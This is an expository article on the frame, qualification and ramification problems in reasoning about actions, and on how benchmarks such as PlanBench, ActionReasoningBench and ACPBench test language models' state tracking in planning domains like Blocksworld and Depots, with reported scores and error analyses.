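# How language models reason about actions: what changes, what stays the same and what can block an effect

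## Actions, facts and three old problems

Reasoning about actions and change is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with predicting what the world will be like after someone acts in it. Researchers took it up in the 1960s, with programs that drew conclusions from sentences of formal logic. In recent years they have asked the same questions of language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. This interest is partly practical, because people now let these models edit files, order goods and direct robots, and a model that mispredicts the result of one step will probably choose the next step badly.

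Someone who moves a lit lamp from a desk to a shelf assumes that the books on the desk will stay where they are and that the cord is long enough, and expects the desk to get darker. Logicians have named the problem behind each of these judgements. The frame problem is how to conclude that unaffected facts, such as the position of the books, stay the same without listing them all. The qualification problem is how to deal with the endless things, such as a short cord, that could stop an action from working. The ramification problem is how to account for indirect effects, such as the darker desk, that nobody would mention when describing the action. In their survey chapter *Reasoning about Action and Change*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) trace the frame problem to a 1969 article by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. They credit the qualification problem to McCarthy in 1977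 and the ramification problem to Finger in 1987.

### A world with three blocks

Most of the vocabulary is easiest to learn in Blocksworld, a toy world that planning researchers have used for decades. It has a table, some blocks and one hand that can hold one block at a time. Suppose there are three blocks, A, B and C. Block A is on B, B and C are on the table, and the hand is empty.

A *fluent* is a fact about the world that actions can change, such as "A is on B". With three blocks, there are sixteen fluents: six of the form on(x, y), three each for on-table(x), clear(x) and holding(x), and one for whether the hand is empty. A block is clear when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. A *state* makes each fluent either true or false. Sixteen fluents allow 65,536 combinations, but only 22 of them describe an arrangement that three blocks and a hand could be in. The rest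 break a *state constraint*, which is a rule that holds in every state, such as the rule that A and B cannot each be on top of the other.

An *action* takes the world from one state to another. The four actions in Blocksworld are picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, defines an action by its preconditions and effects. The *preconditions* are the fluents that must hold before anyone can carry out the action. The *effects* are the fluents that it makes true (the add effects) and those that it makes false (the delete effects). To unstack A from B, A must be on B, A must be clear, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards, B is clear and the hand holds A, while A is no longer on B, A no longer counts as clear, and the hand is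 no longer empty.

Planning programs read such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Names that begin with a question mark are variables, which stand for any block:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (not (arm-empty)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (clear ?y) (holding ?x)))
```

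*Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) contains a full Blocksworld domain of this kind, and the definitions of the other three actions are no longer than this one. Applying the action to A and B in the starting state gives the following result.

| Fluent | Before | After unstacking A from B |
|---|---|---|
| on(A, B) | true | false |
| clear(A) | true | false |
| clear(B) | false | true |
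| holding(A) | false | true |
| arm-empty | true | false |
| on-table(B) | true | true |
| on-table(C) | true | true |
| clear(C) | true | true |
| the eight others, such as on(C, B) | false | false |

Filling in the "after" column is an example of *projection*, which means finding the state that results from a starting state and a sequence of actions. A longer sequence takes one such step for each action. If the hand next stacks A on C, then A is on C, C is no longer clear, B is still clear and the hand is empty again.

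*Executability* is the question of whether an action's preconditions hold in the current state. In the starting state, the hand cannot pick up B because A is on it. *Plan verification* combines executability and projection. Take the goal "B is on A" and the plan: unstack A from B, put A down, pick up B, stack B on A. Each action is executable in the state where it occurs, and the last state satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid. Without the second step, the plan fails because the hand cannot pick up B while it is still holding A. A plan can also be invalid even if every action is executable. For example, unstacking A and putting it down leaves B on the table, not on A.

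### The frame problem

Five fluents changed in the table above and eleven did not. Anyone who reads the description of unstacking would correctly assume, without noticing, that those eleven stayed the same, but this does not follow logically from the description.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue. A logical conclusion must hold in every situation that fits the premises, and both rules can hold in a world where moving an object changes its colour.

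The obvious fix is to add *frame axioms*, statements that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. McCarthy and Hayes found they needed such axioms when they tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed until they added the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking in the telephone book.

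One such premise is easy to add, but the number needed grows quickly. With n actions and m fluents there are n × m action-fluent pairs, and since most actions leave most fluents unchanged, nearly every pair needs its own "nothing changes" statement. The three-block world has 18 actions, once block names replace the variables, and 16 fluents, which makes 288 pairs. Effects account for 84 of these, and the other 204 need frame axioms. With ten blocks there are 200 actions and 121 fluents, and 23,220 frame axioms are needed. A logician can shorten the list by writing general formulas with variables, but somebody must still think of each combination, and a program must still reason through them. The frame problem is how to reach the same conclusions without writing the list.

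### Reiter's successor state axiom

Raymond Reiter published the best-known solution in 1991. It uses the situation calculus, the logical language that McCarthy and Hayes introduced. In this language, *s* stands for a situation and do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action *a* in *s*. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 2018) sets out the derivation step by step.

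For a fluent F, collect every condition under which some action makes F true, and call the combined formula γ⁺. Do the same for every condition under which some action makes F false, and call it γ⁻. Then comes the *completeness assumption*: γ⁺ and γ⁻ cover all the ways in which F can change. Under that assumption, if F went from false to true, γ⁺ must have held, and if it went from true to false, γ⁻ must have held. The result is one axiom per fluent, which applies to any action that is possible in *s*:

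F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

For the fluent "B is on the table", γ⁺ is "the action is putting B down" and γ⁻ is "the action is picking B up". Read aloud, the axiom becomes: *B is on the table after an action if and only if the action was putting B down, or B was on the table already and the action was not picking B up.*

Persistence now follows by ordinary proof. For example, we can prove that B is still on the table after the hand unstacks A from B and then stacks A on C. Stacking A on C neither picks B up nor puts it down, so B is on the table at the end if and only if it was there one step earlier. Unstacking A from B also does neither, so B was there one step earlier if and only if it was there at the start, and it was. Logicians call this method of working backward *regression*.

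This approach needs fewer axioms because the variable *a* ranges over all actions at once. If we add painting to the three-block world, we don't have to write that painting leaves B on the table, because painting appears in neither γ⁺ nor γ⁻. As Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues explain, the number of axioms is then on the order of the number of fluents, whereas the number of explicit frame axioms would grow with fluents times actions. For three blocks, that means 16 axioms instead of 204.

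The word "sometimes" in the title of Reiter's 1991 paper is justified, because the solution works only if the completeness assumption holds. Bacchus and colleagues warn that the solution presupposes a world without state constraints, because a constraint can introduce effects that no action description mentions. Worlds with several agents pose another difficulty. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, which takes a similar approach, finds no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents.

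### Inertia as a default

Everyday reasoning about persistence is looser than Reiter's axiom. People assume that things stay as they were unless something changes them, and they give up that assumption when they learn more. This default assumption is called *inertia*. Suppose the hand lifts A off B, and an observer concludes that C is still standing on the table. The observer then learns that a short string ties A to C. The observer must now withdraw the conclusion, even though none of the earlier information was false.

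Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion, so it cannot directly express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the rule "moving an object does not change its colour" fails when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Whoever wrote the rule may never have thought of that exception, but should still be able to use the rule. From the late 1970s onwards, logicians built *non-monotonic* systems, in which a conclusion can rest on the absence of contrary information. Early versions gave wrong answers in surprisingly simple stories, the most famous being the Yale shooting problem, but according to the Encyclopedia, the technical frame problem is now more or less solved.

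The usual justification for inertia is that most actions leave most things unchanged. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this depends on which facts one counts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on, so flipping the switch changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Nobody would put fridgeons into a planning problem, but the example shows that inertia is a sensible default only for a well-chosen set of fluents, and the person using the logic has to choose that set.

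Philosophers also use "frame problem" in a broader sense. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts, and Fodor asked how a machine could determine which of its beliefs an action gives it reason to re-examine. This is a general question about relevance, which the technical solutions do not address. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers its link to the original problem superficial.

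### The qualification problem and the rowboat

Inertia concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Whether the action works is a separate question, but its formal treatment also depends on a complete list, in this case of preconditions. In the situation calculus, a precondition axiom has the form "action *a* is possible if and only if ...". Bacchus and colleagues give one for a robot, which can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, it is next to the object, and the object is not heavy. The "if" causes trouble, unlike the "only if", because it means that these conditions are sufficient and nothing else can go wrong.

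McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) uses the example of a rowboat to show why nobody can keep that promise. Someone can row across a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and compatible with each other. We can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy imagined a puzzle-solver who objects that the boat might leak and, once the puzzle-setter rules out leaks, that a sea monster might swallow it.

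McCarthy's remedy was to write the rule that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. The program then conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. McCarthy applied the same idea to moving one block onto another, which succeeds unless something prevents it. The known obstacles are that one of the two things is not a block, that one of them has something on top of it, or that the block being moved is too heavy. If the facts establish none of these, the program assumes that the move will work. If facts added later show that the block is too heavy, the program withdraws the conclusion.

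McCarthy conceded that "it works unless something prevents it" has almost no content if taken literally. The rule is useful because it leads a reasoner to plan on using the boat. McCarthy also rejected the suggestion that one should simply treat sea monsters as improbable. People settle on the normal reading of the situation before they think of sea monsters, so they have no probability to consult.

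Circumscription specifies how a program should handle the obstacles listed in its model, but it cannot add ones that nobody wrote down. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues conclude from this that the qualification problem arises as soon as someone starts to model a physical situation, because every model leaves things out, and that it is not really about notation. Their example is a light switch that works normally unless a war has destroyed the power line to the house.

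### The ramification problem and the clear block

When the hand lifts A off B, B becomes clear. The PDDL description above lists this effect explicitly as `(clear ?y)`. Alternatively, a single general rule could state that a block is clear when nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it. The description of unstacking would then only need to include that A is in the hand and no longer on B, and it would follow from the rule that B is clear. A fluent whose value depends on other fluents in this way is a *derived fluent*. The ramification problem is how to obtain such indirect effects without listing them in each action.

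*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024), another set of tests for language models, rewrites several standard planning worlds along these lines. In its Blocksworld, the fluent "clear" depends on the fluent "on", and a further fluent, "stable", is true of a block that is clear and on the table. Lifting A off B therefore makes B clear and, if B is on the table, stable as well. Neither change appears in the action's description.

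General rules shorten the descriptions and suit the way people talk about actions, but they also conflict with inertia. Before the action, B was not clear. If unstacking has no stated effect on clear(B), B stays not clear by default. This contradicts the rule, since nothing is on B any more and nobody is holding it, so the formalism needs a way to give the rule priority. One simple method, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe, applies inertia only to the basic fluents and then works out the derived ones from their new values. This is adequate for "clear", but logicians took much longer to work out which facts should change in general when a constraint would otherwise fail.

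### Why PDDL guarantees persistence and English does not

PDDL handles the frame problem by stipulating how to compute the next state. The next state is the set of fluents that are true now, minus the action's delete effects, plus its add effects, or s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). This rule removes the need for frame axioms or defeasible defaults. For example, block C is still on the table after the hand unstacks A because the action doesn't delete that fluent.

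The qualification problem disappears in the same way, because the listed preconditions are taken to be complete. Glued blocks, for example, do not exist unless the author has put glue into the domain. Ramifications are indirect effects, and in a basic PDDL action like the one above, the author has to write them out. If the author forgets `(clear ?y)`, a planning program will still treat B as covered when nothing is on it, and will rule out picking it up. The recipe therefore guarantees that the program computes exactly what the description implies, but the author is still responsible for making the description fit the world.

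A language model usually gets a description of the problem in English. The Blocksworld prompt that Valmeekam and colleagues wrote lists the four actions, the restrictions on them and some of their effects. It doesn't state that other facts stay the same, or that a block becomes clear when another comes off it, although its definition of "clear" implies the second. These omissions aren't a fault in the prompt, because people writing ordinary English rely on readers to fill in such facts. McCarthy had already noticed this in the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals who have to cross a river, which doesn't mention that rowing leaves the number of missionaries unchanged.

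A human reader assumes that facts an action doesn't affect stay the same. Much of the time a language model does too, since it has been trained on countless descriptions of things staying where somebody put them. But a model produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and nothing in that procedure forces it to keep unaffected fluents unchanged. *Code over Words* (2026) describes such models as predicting from statistical patterns without enforcing consistency across changing states. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of systems that predict how their surroundings will develop, makes a similar point with the example of a generated sequence that looks smooth throughout but has a falling cup pass through a solid table. These observations don't measure how often models are right. A model without any guarantee of consistency may still be right nearly every time,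 and experiments are needed to find out how often it is.

*ProRAC* (2025), which presents a method for having a language model work through a sequence of actions and explicitly update the state, sorts the errors it found under the three classical problems. Sometimes a model changed the state of objects that had nothing to do with the action. Sometimes it updated one affected object but overlooked the indirect effects on others. And sometimes it added a precondition of its own and declared an executable action impossible. *ProRAC* files this last error under the qualification problem, although McCarthy's concern was that the list of conditions would never be long enough, and here the model added to a list that was already complete.

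## How models are tested on actions and their effects

Measuring how often a model correctly predicts the result of an action requires questions with indisputable answers. Everyday stories rarely provide them because readers can disagree about details, such as whether a lamp's cord is long enough. PDDL domains provide them because a program can compute the next state from the description. Researchers have turned such domains into at least five tests for language models: TRAC, PlanBench, ActionReasoningBench, ACPBench and ACPBench Hard.

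### From a planning domain to a question

Handa and colleagues built ActionReasoningBench from eight domains of the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. In one domain, Depots, trucks carry crates between depots and distributors, and hoists lift the crates on and off pallets. The other seven are Blocksworld, Driverlog, Grippers, Mystery, Satellite, Spanner and Visitall.

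In each domain, the researchers used a planning program to find plans that lead from a starting state to a goal, which guaranteed that the sequences of actions were executable. They then converted the domain into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy given rules. Answer set programming is non-monotonic, so it can express inertia directly. The solver computes every fluent's value after each action in the plan.

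Templates turn these computed states into questions, with slots for the actions and the facts to ask about. The last step is to put everything into English and vary the wording. In one Depots question, the fact that a hoist is free appears as "is available", "is available for work" and "is accessible", depending on the hoist. This variation makes the questions read less like code, but it can also lead a model to misread them for reasons that have nothing to do with actions.

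*ProRAC* reproduces a short item from Depots. At the start, crate 0 is on pallet 6 at distributor 2, crates 0 and 1 are both clear (nothing is on top of them), and truck 2 is at depot 1. The only action is driving truck 2 from depot 1 to depot 0. A truck must be at the place it leaves, and truck 2 is at depot 1, so the action is executable. It deletes "truck 2 is at depot 1" and adds "truck 2 is at depot 0". Every other fluent keeps its value. The question is whether all the statements in a list of negative statements are true. The first is "crate0 is not clear of any crates". Driving doesn't affect crates, so crate 0 is still clear. The first statement is therefore false, which makes the correct answer "false".

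The only action moves a truck, but the answer depends on a crate that stayed where it was, so the item tests persistence. The test is lenient because one false statement makes the whole list false. A model that tracks several crates incorrectly will still give the right answer as long as it classifies any statement as false. When the correct answer is "true", the model has to get every statement right.

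### How the five tests differ

TRAC is the simplest of these benchmarks. He, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Exploring the Capacity of Pretrained Language Models for Reasoning about Actions and Change*. It uses only Blocksworld, with action sequences of at most five steps. Besides projection, executability and plan verification, it tests goal recognition (working out what goal a series of actions serves).

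PlanBench is larger, with about 26,250 prompts, and focuses more on making plans. It uses Blocksworld and Logistics, a domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Valmeekam and colleagues also made disguised versions of both, in which misleading words or random strings replace the familiar names. The disguised problems would be no harder for a planning program, because their structure is the same, but a model that relies on training text about stacking blocks could no longer use it.

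In PlanBench, a program translates a model's plan back into formal notation, and a plan validator then executes it. The validator accepts any plan that works. In one example, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It first took the red block off a blue one, which was unnecessary, so its plan had six steps when four were enough. The plan counted as correct, but the two extra steps would have made it wrong in PlanBench's separate test of finding an optimal plan.

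When a plan fails, it is hard to tell which judgement the model got wrong. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits planning into seven smaller tasks across 13 domains. Three correspond to judgements from the previous section: applicability (can this action be executed now?), progression (what holds after this action?) and validation (does this sequence work and reach the goal?). The other four require looking further ahead, for example to decide whether a fact could ever become true. Every question is either true/false or multiple choice with four options.

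Kokel and colleagues took unusual care in their progression questions to test whether models track what an action leaves unchanged. For each action, they sorted the facts into four groups: those that stayed true, those that stayed false, those that became true and those that became false. The true/false questions sample from all four groups, so a model cannot do well by attending only to what changed.

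*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 13 domains but requires open answers, because real planners don't choose from a short list of options. It also adds the task of naming an action that brings the goal closer. There are eight tasks, with ten questions for each task in each domain, or 1,040 questions in all. In one progression question, someone loads package p3 into truck t1, and the model must list every fact that becomes true and every fact that becomes false. The correct answer is that the package is in the truck and no longer at its old location.

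| Test | Domains | Length of sequences | Tasks | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC | Blocksworld | up to 5 actions | 4 | true/false |
| PlanBench | Blocksworld and Logistics, plain and disguised | whole plans | 8 | mostly plans and descriptions of results |
| ActionReasoningBench | 8 | up to 19 actions | 6 | true/false and free answers |
| ACPBench | 13 | one action for applicability and progression, whole plans for validation | 7 | true/false and four options |
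| ACPBench Hard | the same 13 | as in ACPBench | 8 | lists, plans, single facts or actions, or the position of a faulty action |

### Scores from 2024 and later

Handa and colleagues used ActionReasoningBench to test models that were current in 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, and reported average scores in its six categories.

| Category | What the model has to work out | Average accuracy |
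|---|---|---|
| Fluent tracking | facts about a particular object after the actions | 73.6% |
| State tracking | the whole state after the actions | 65.6% |
| Effects of actions | what a further action changes | 62.4% |
| Action executability | whether the actions are possible in sequence | 58.7% |
| Composite questions | several of these judgements together | 51.2% |
| Numerical reasoning | counts, such as how many facts hold | 33.2% |

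The score for executability is low even though each action has only a few preconditions to check. To check the nineteenth action, a model must first work out what the previous eighteen did, so errors can accumulate. If a model handled each step correctly 97% of the time, and any error made the final answer wrong, it would get a 19-step sequence right only 56% of the time. A separate set of questions about indirect effects was even harder.

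Later measurements look better. *ProRAC* reports results for GPT-4o and for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, on seven of the eight domains, after correcting some of the answer key. With no special prompting, GPT-4o averages 81% for executability, 78% for effects, 84% for fluent tracking and 76% for state tracking, while DeepSeek-V3 averages 86%, 79%, 85% and 75%. Executability is no longer the weakest of the four. However, the original averages included smaller models and the two studies used different sets of questions, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the corrected answers.

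The scores behind these averages also vary widely between domains. GPT-4o got 98% of the executability questions right in Depots and 69% in Visitall, where an agent moves around a grid. Its score for effects in Mystery was only 46%. Some of these figures are based on about two dozen questions, so one answer can change them by about four percentage points.

TRAC had become too easy to be a very useful test of such models. GPT-4o scored 95% on projection, 97% on executability and 89% on plan verification, and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 95% on each. On ACPBench, Kokel and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 82% on true/false questions and 75% on four-option questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 90% and 87%. All of these models are from 2024, so their scores are best read as a baseline for that period, not a measure of what models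 can do in late 2026.

Training on similar questions can also raise a model's score a lot. Kokel and colleagues trained a small model, Granite 8B, on questions from eight of their domains, and its true/false score in those domains rose from 51% to 96%. In the five domains left out of the training, its score rose from 45% to 81%, close to the best large models. The model learned something general, but the gap between 96% and 81% suggests that part of what it learned applied only to the domains it was trained on.

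### How the scoring affects the result

A model that guesses will get about half of true/false questions right and about a quarter of questions with four options. Some ACPBench scores are probably no better than guessing. On the true/false questions about whether a fact could ever become true, six quite different models, from Gemma 7B to Llama 2 70B, all scored exactly 53.08%, or 69 correct answers out of 130. The most likely explanation is that each model answered every question with the same word, either "true" or "false", and that answer was correct for 69 of them.

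Open questions make lucky guesses much rarer, but the scoring can be strict. In ACPBench Hard, a model asked which actions are possible must list all of them and nothing else. A list with one omission gets the same score as a blank answer. Suppose that eight actions are possible and a model recognises each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Even if it never adds a wrong action, its list will be correct only 43% of the time. GPT-4o's results on the two tests show how much the format can matter.

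| GPT-4o's accuracy | True/false | Four options | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 97% | 89% | 25% |
| Progression | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| Validation | 62% | 54% | 62% |

Recognising that a given action is possible is easier than finding every possible action, so GPT-4o's drop from 97% to 25% doesn't mean that it lacked knowledge of the rules in the second test. The open-ended question is probably closer to the real task for an agent that has to choose its own next step, although an agent can often manage with an incomplete list. When Kokel and colleagues gave partial credit to lists that left actions out but invented none, o1-preview's score rose from 44% to 57%, and that of Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, rose from 10% to 38%. Much of Mixtral's apparent failure therefore came from leaving out possible actions.

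Validation is the exception in the table. In the open version, the model must give the position of the first impossible action. In the four-option version, it must distinguish a working plan from three kinds of faulty sequence, which may be harder. But it is also easy to get a position slightly wrong. When o1-preview gave a wrong position, it was off by exactly one in 86% of cases. Most of the smaller models seem to have done little to work out the position, since most of their answers were 1, 10 or 100.

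Scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o scored 97% on true/false applicability questions when the prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step, but 68% when it included neither. On the four-option version, removing both lowered its score only from 89% to 83%. ACPBench Hard also limited most models to 1,000 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) per answer, and a model that reasons at length can reach that limit before it gives its answer.

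A benchmark also needs a way to grade free-form answers. ActionReasoningBench uses another language model for this, and Kokel and colleagues object that such grading is not robust. A grader that is unreliable about actions may overlook a missing fact or reject a correct answer because its wording is unfamiliar. ACPBench Hard uses programs instead. For a list of effects, the program compares the answer with the computed lists. Other questions have too many correct answers to store, so the program has to do some planning to check them. For example, if a model answers that a fact can never become true, and that fact is not on a stored list, a planner searches for a way to make it true. The answer is correct if there isn't one.

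### Wrong answers in the key

Automatic grading is unreliable when the reference answers are wrong. *ProRAC* reports several mislabelled questions in ActionReasoningBench and a suspected systematic fault. Some executability questions were labelled "true" even though one of the actions was impossible, and others had the opposite error. In questions about the resulting state, the label sometimes contradicted the state that the actions produce. The paper gives no count of the errors, and its corrections cover only those found during a review of the models' responses, not the whole test.

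The example it prints is a Depots question with 19 actions. First, hoist 0 lifts crate 2 at depot 0. Then hoist 1, at depot 1, puts crate 2 down on a pallet. The second action is impossible because hoist 1 is empty and crate 2 is still hanging from hoist 0, but the answer key has "true".

The 19 sentences are in alphabetical order, which suggests that the original order of the actions was lost when the plan was translated into English. The actions can be carried out in a different order. Truck 1 drives to depot 0, hoist 0 lifts crate 2 and loads it, the truck drives back to depot 1, and hoist 1 unloads the crate and puts it on the pallet. The other 13 actions also fit into an executable order. The label was therefore probably correct for the plan that the planning program found, but a model that tracked every crate correctly through the sentences as written would have answered "false" and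 been marked wrong.

If many long sequences were shuffled in this way, it would have lowered the executability scores in particular, because a shuffled plan usually contains an impossible step. It would also have favoured models that answered "true" without checking. This is a reason to treat the original 58.7% with caution and not to make much of the fact that it is lower than the score for tracking the whole state.

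### Sorting errors under the classical problems

A score doesn't show why an answer was wrong. *ProRAC* sorts errors under the three classical problems, using answers from both ordinary prompting and the paper's own method. The analysis is qualitative and gives no counts, so it shows that each kind of error occurs but not which is most common.

The group names are also imprecise. The frame group includes spurious changes, in which an unrelated object changes, but also cases in which an object that should have changed did not. In the latter cases, the error is too much persistence rather than too little.

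The paper's example of the ramification problem comes from Blocksworld. Someone moves a block from the top of another block to the table. The model's answer lists the moved block as clear but omits that the block underneath is now clear too. The omitted effect is indirect only if the action's description leaves it out, and the paper's description of Depots explicitly includes the fact that lifting a crate clears whatever was under it. If a model misses an effect that is in the description, it has failed to use a stated fact, which is a simpler failure than not deriving an unstated one.

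The qualification group includes invented preconditions, which were especially common with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It also includes cases in which a model failed to recognize that an action's preconditions already held. A final group has no classical name because the mistakes came before any action. For example, a model correctly identified that a crate was on a pallet but failed to conclude that the pallet was not clear.

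Final answers alone do not show why a model made a mistake. If a model wrongly answers "false" when asked whether a hoist can lift a crate, it may have invented a rule about the crate's weight, or it may have got the crate's location wrong after an earlier step. Only the model's written working can show which error occurred, provided it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### What a complete list of preconditions leaves out

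These tests are difficult to use for studying the qualification problem because the preconditions in a PDDL domain form a complete list, unlike the obstacles to using McCarthy's rowboat. In Depots, a hoist can lift a crate if the hoist is free, the two are in the same place, the crate is on the stated surface and nothing is on top of the crate. The domain does not include other obstacles, such as a loss of power. When a prompt gives the model all of these conditions, the model only has to check a short list against the current state.

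The English prompts do not always state that the list of conditions is complete. PlanBench's Blocksworld prompt says the model can *only* pick up a block if the block is clear and on the table. This makes the conditions necessary, but not explicitly sufficient. If a model refused to pick up a block because it might be glued down, its answer would not contradict the prompt. The validator would still mark the answer wrong, and most people would agree, because they assume such puzzles have no hidden obstacles.

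ACPBench leaves more of the rules unstated. Its description of Logistics explains that trucks drive within a city and aeroplanes fly between airports, but not that a truck and a package must be in the same place before the package can be loaded. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL files to the English text in ACPBench Hard, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 21% to 32% for applicability and from 76% to 88% for progression. The incomplete English descriptions probably caused some of its earlier mistakes.

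Even then, the answer key follows a complete list that the model cannot see. A model gains points for assuming that the truck must be next to the package and loses points for assuming that the truck needs fuel. Both assumptions are reasonable for real trucks, but the domain's author wrote down only the first. To test whether a model notices a real obstacle that nobody has mentioned, an experimenter has to leave the obstacle out of the description and still count it in the answer.

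## Facts that should stay the same

The complete lists in a planning domain make hidden obstacles hard to study but persistence easy to test. If a model's answer changes a fact that the action didn't affect, the answer is wrong. Working out what kind of mistake the model made is harder.

### Four kinds of error

In the three-block world, suppose the hand unstacks A from B and then stacks it on C. Now A is on C, B and C are still on the table, A and B are clear, and the hand is empty. A model can misdescribe this state in at least four ways.

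| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Spurious change | B is no longer on the table |
| Dropped fact | the answer never mentions where B is |
| Old value beside the new one | A is on C, and A is also on B |
| Ignored action | the hand is still holding A, as if it had never stacked the block |

How much an omitted fact matters depends on how people read the answer. In a PDDL state, an unlisted fact counts as false, so leaving out "B is on the table" amounts to denying it. In an English description, the omission might only mean that B didn't seem worth mentioning.

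Spurious changes and dropped facts occur when a model fails to keep a fact that should have stayed the same, while leftover values and ignored actions occur when it keeps a fact that should have changed. Making a model more reluctant to change facts would therefore reduce some of these errors and increase others. Some are also easier to catch. A program can reject a state with A in two places without knowing the right answer, but it would need the right answer to reject a state in which the hand still holds A, because that state is possible.

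### Objects in two places at once

In *What's the Plan?*, Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024) gave seven models a starting state and a sequence of actions in five planning domains, and asked for the resulting state. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 69% of its answers correct, followed by Llama 3 70B with 39% and the other five with between 11% and 26%. These models are old, but the pattern of their errors is still informative. Llama 3 matched GPT-4 Turbo on single actions but fell behind as the sequences grew longer. Across the models, the success rate was on average 80% lower with seven actions than with one.

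In a second experiment, the models were given a description of a state and had to pick the one executable action out of four. GPT-4 Turbo picked correctly 71% of the time, but only 38% in Minigrid, a domain with locked doors. That is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Losing track of earlier actions can't explain these errors, since the prompt described the current state.

Hirsch and colleagues also read 30 of the wrong state descriptions and found two common kinds of mistake. Sometimes a model described an object as being in two places or conditions at once. For example, a ball was both in the robot's gripper and in room 2, and a block was clear although another block was on top of it. At other times a model ignored an action and described a door as still locked after the robot had unlocked it. The researchers don't report how many of the 30 were of each kind, and the two can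 be hard to tell apart. For example, one answer said a car was still at its original dock after it had boarded a ferry. That answer puts the car in two places if it also says the car is on board, and ignores the boarding if it doesn't.

Both of these mistakes show too much persistence. Yang and Ettinger (2023), in *Can You Follow Me?*, had found mainly the opposite in an early version of ChatGPT. Their test had ten boxes and ten keys. Each step opened one box and took one key, so two of the 20 facts changed and 18 stayed the same. The model then had to mark every fact as true or false. As the number of steps grew, the additional errors came mostly from facts that the latest step hadn't touched. The model sometimes repeated an earlier mistake and sometimes changed a correct value to a wrong one for no reason. It also changed some wrong values back to correct ones, again for no reason, which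 raised its score.

Differences between the tests probably explain some of this disagreement. When each fact has one slot for "true" or "false", an old value can't appear beside a new one, as it can in a free description. With 18 untouched facts at every step, there are also many more chances to change a fact that should stay the same than to miss an update.

Yang and Ettinger also checked whether later states were harder only because they were more complicated. They skipped the early steps and gave ChatGPT the state those steps would have produced. In one version of the test, this raised the share of completely correct states from 22% to 46%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from following a long series of steps, not from the complexity of the state.

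### How rare errors add up

Errors accumulate over both the fluents in a state and the steps in a sequence, so even a very low error rate can make a long projection unreliable. Suppose a state has 30 fluents and a model carries each one over correctly 99.9% of the time at each of 19 steps, the length of the longest sequence in ActionReasoningBench. The model then has 30 × 19 = 570 chances to make an error. If errors are independent, the probability that the whole state is correct at the end is 0.999^570, or about 57%.

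| Accuracy per fluent and step | One given fluent right after 19 steps | All 30 fluents right after 19 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 57% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 94% |

A model could therefore look almost perfect on a test that checks one fact at a time, even if it gets nearly half of complete states wrong.

Yang and Ettinger's results allow a rough check of the assumption that errors are independent. In the version just mentioned, ChatGPT got 92% of individual facts right. Under independence, all 20 facts would be right about 19% of the time (0.92^20), which is close to the observed 22%. In another version, the instructions reversed the usual meanings, so that "OPENED = True" meant that a box had *not* been opened. Here ChatGPT got 77% of the facts right. Independence predicts a completely correct state only 0.5% of the time, but the observed rate was 10%. With only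 50 samples per version, 10% is about five answers, but that is still far more than expected. Errors must have clustered in some answers, probably because reverting to the usual meanings makes many facts wrong at once.

Mistakes are also not independent when one leads to another. If a model places a truck at the wrong depot, it may also misplace every crate the truck later unloads. Later steps are then less reliable than earlier ones, so assuming a constant 99.9% accuracy is too optimistic. Clustered mistakes have the opposite effect, because they leave more states completely correct for the same average accuracy.

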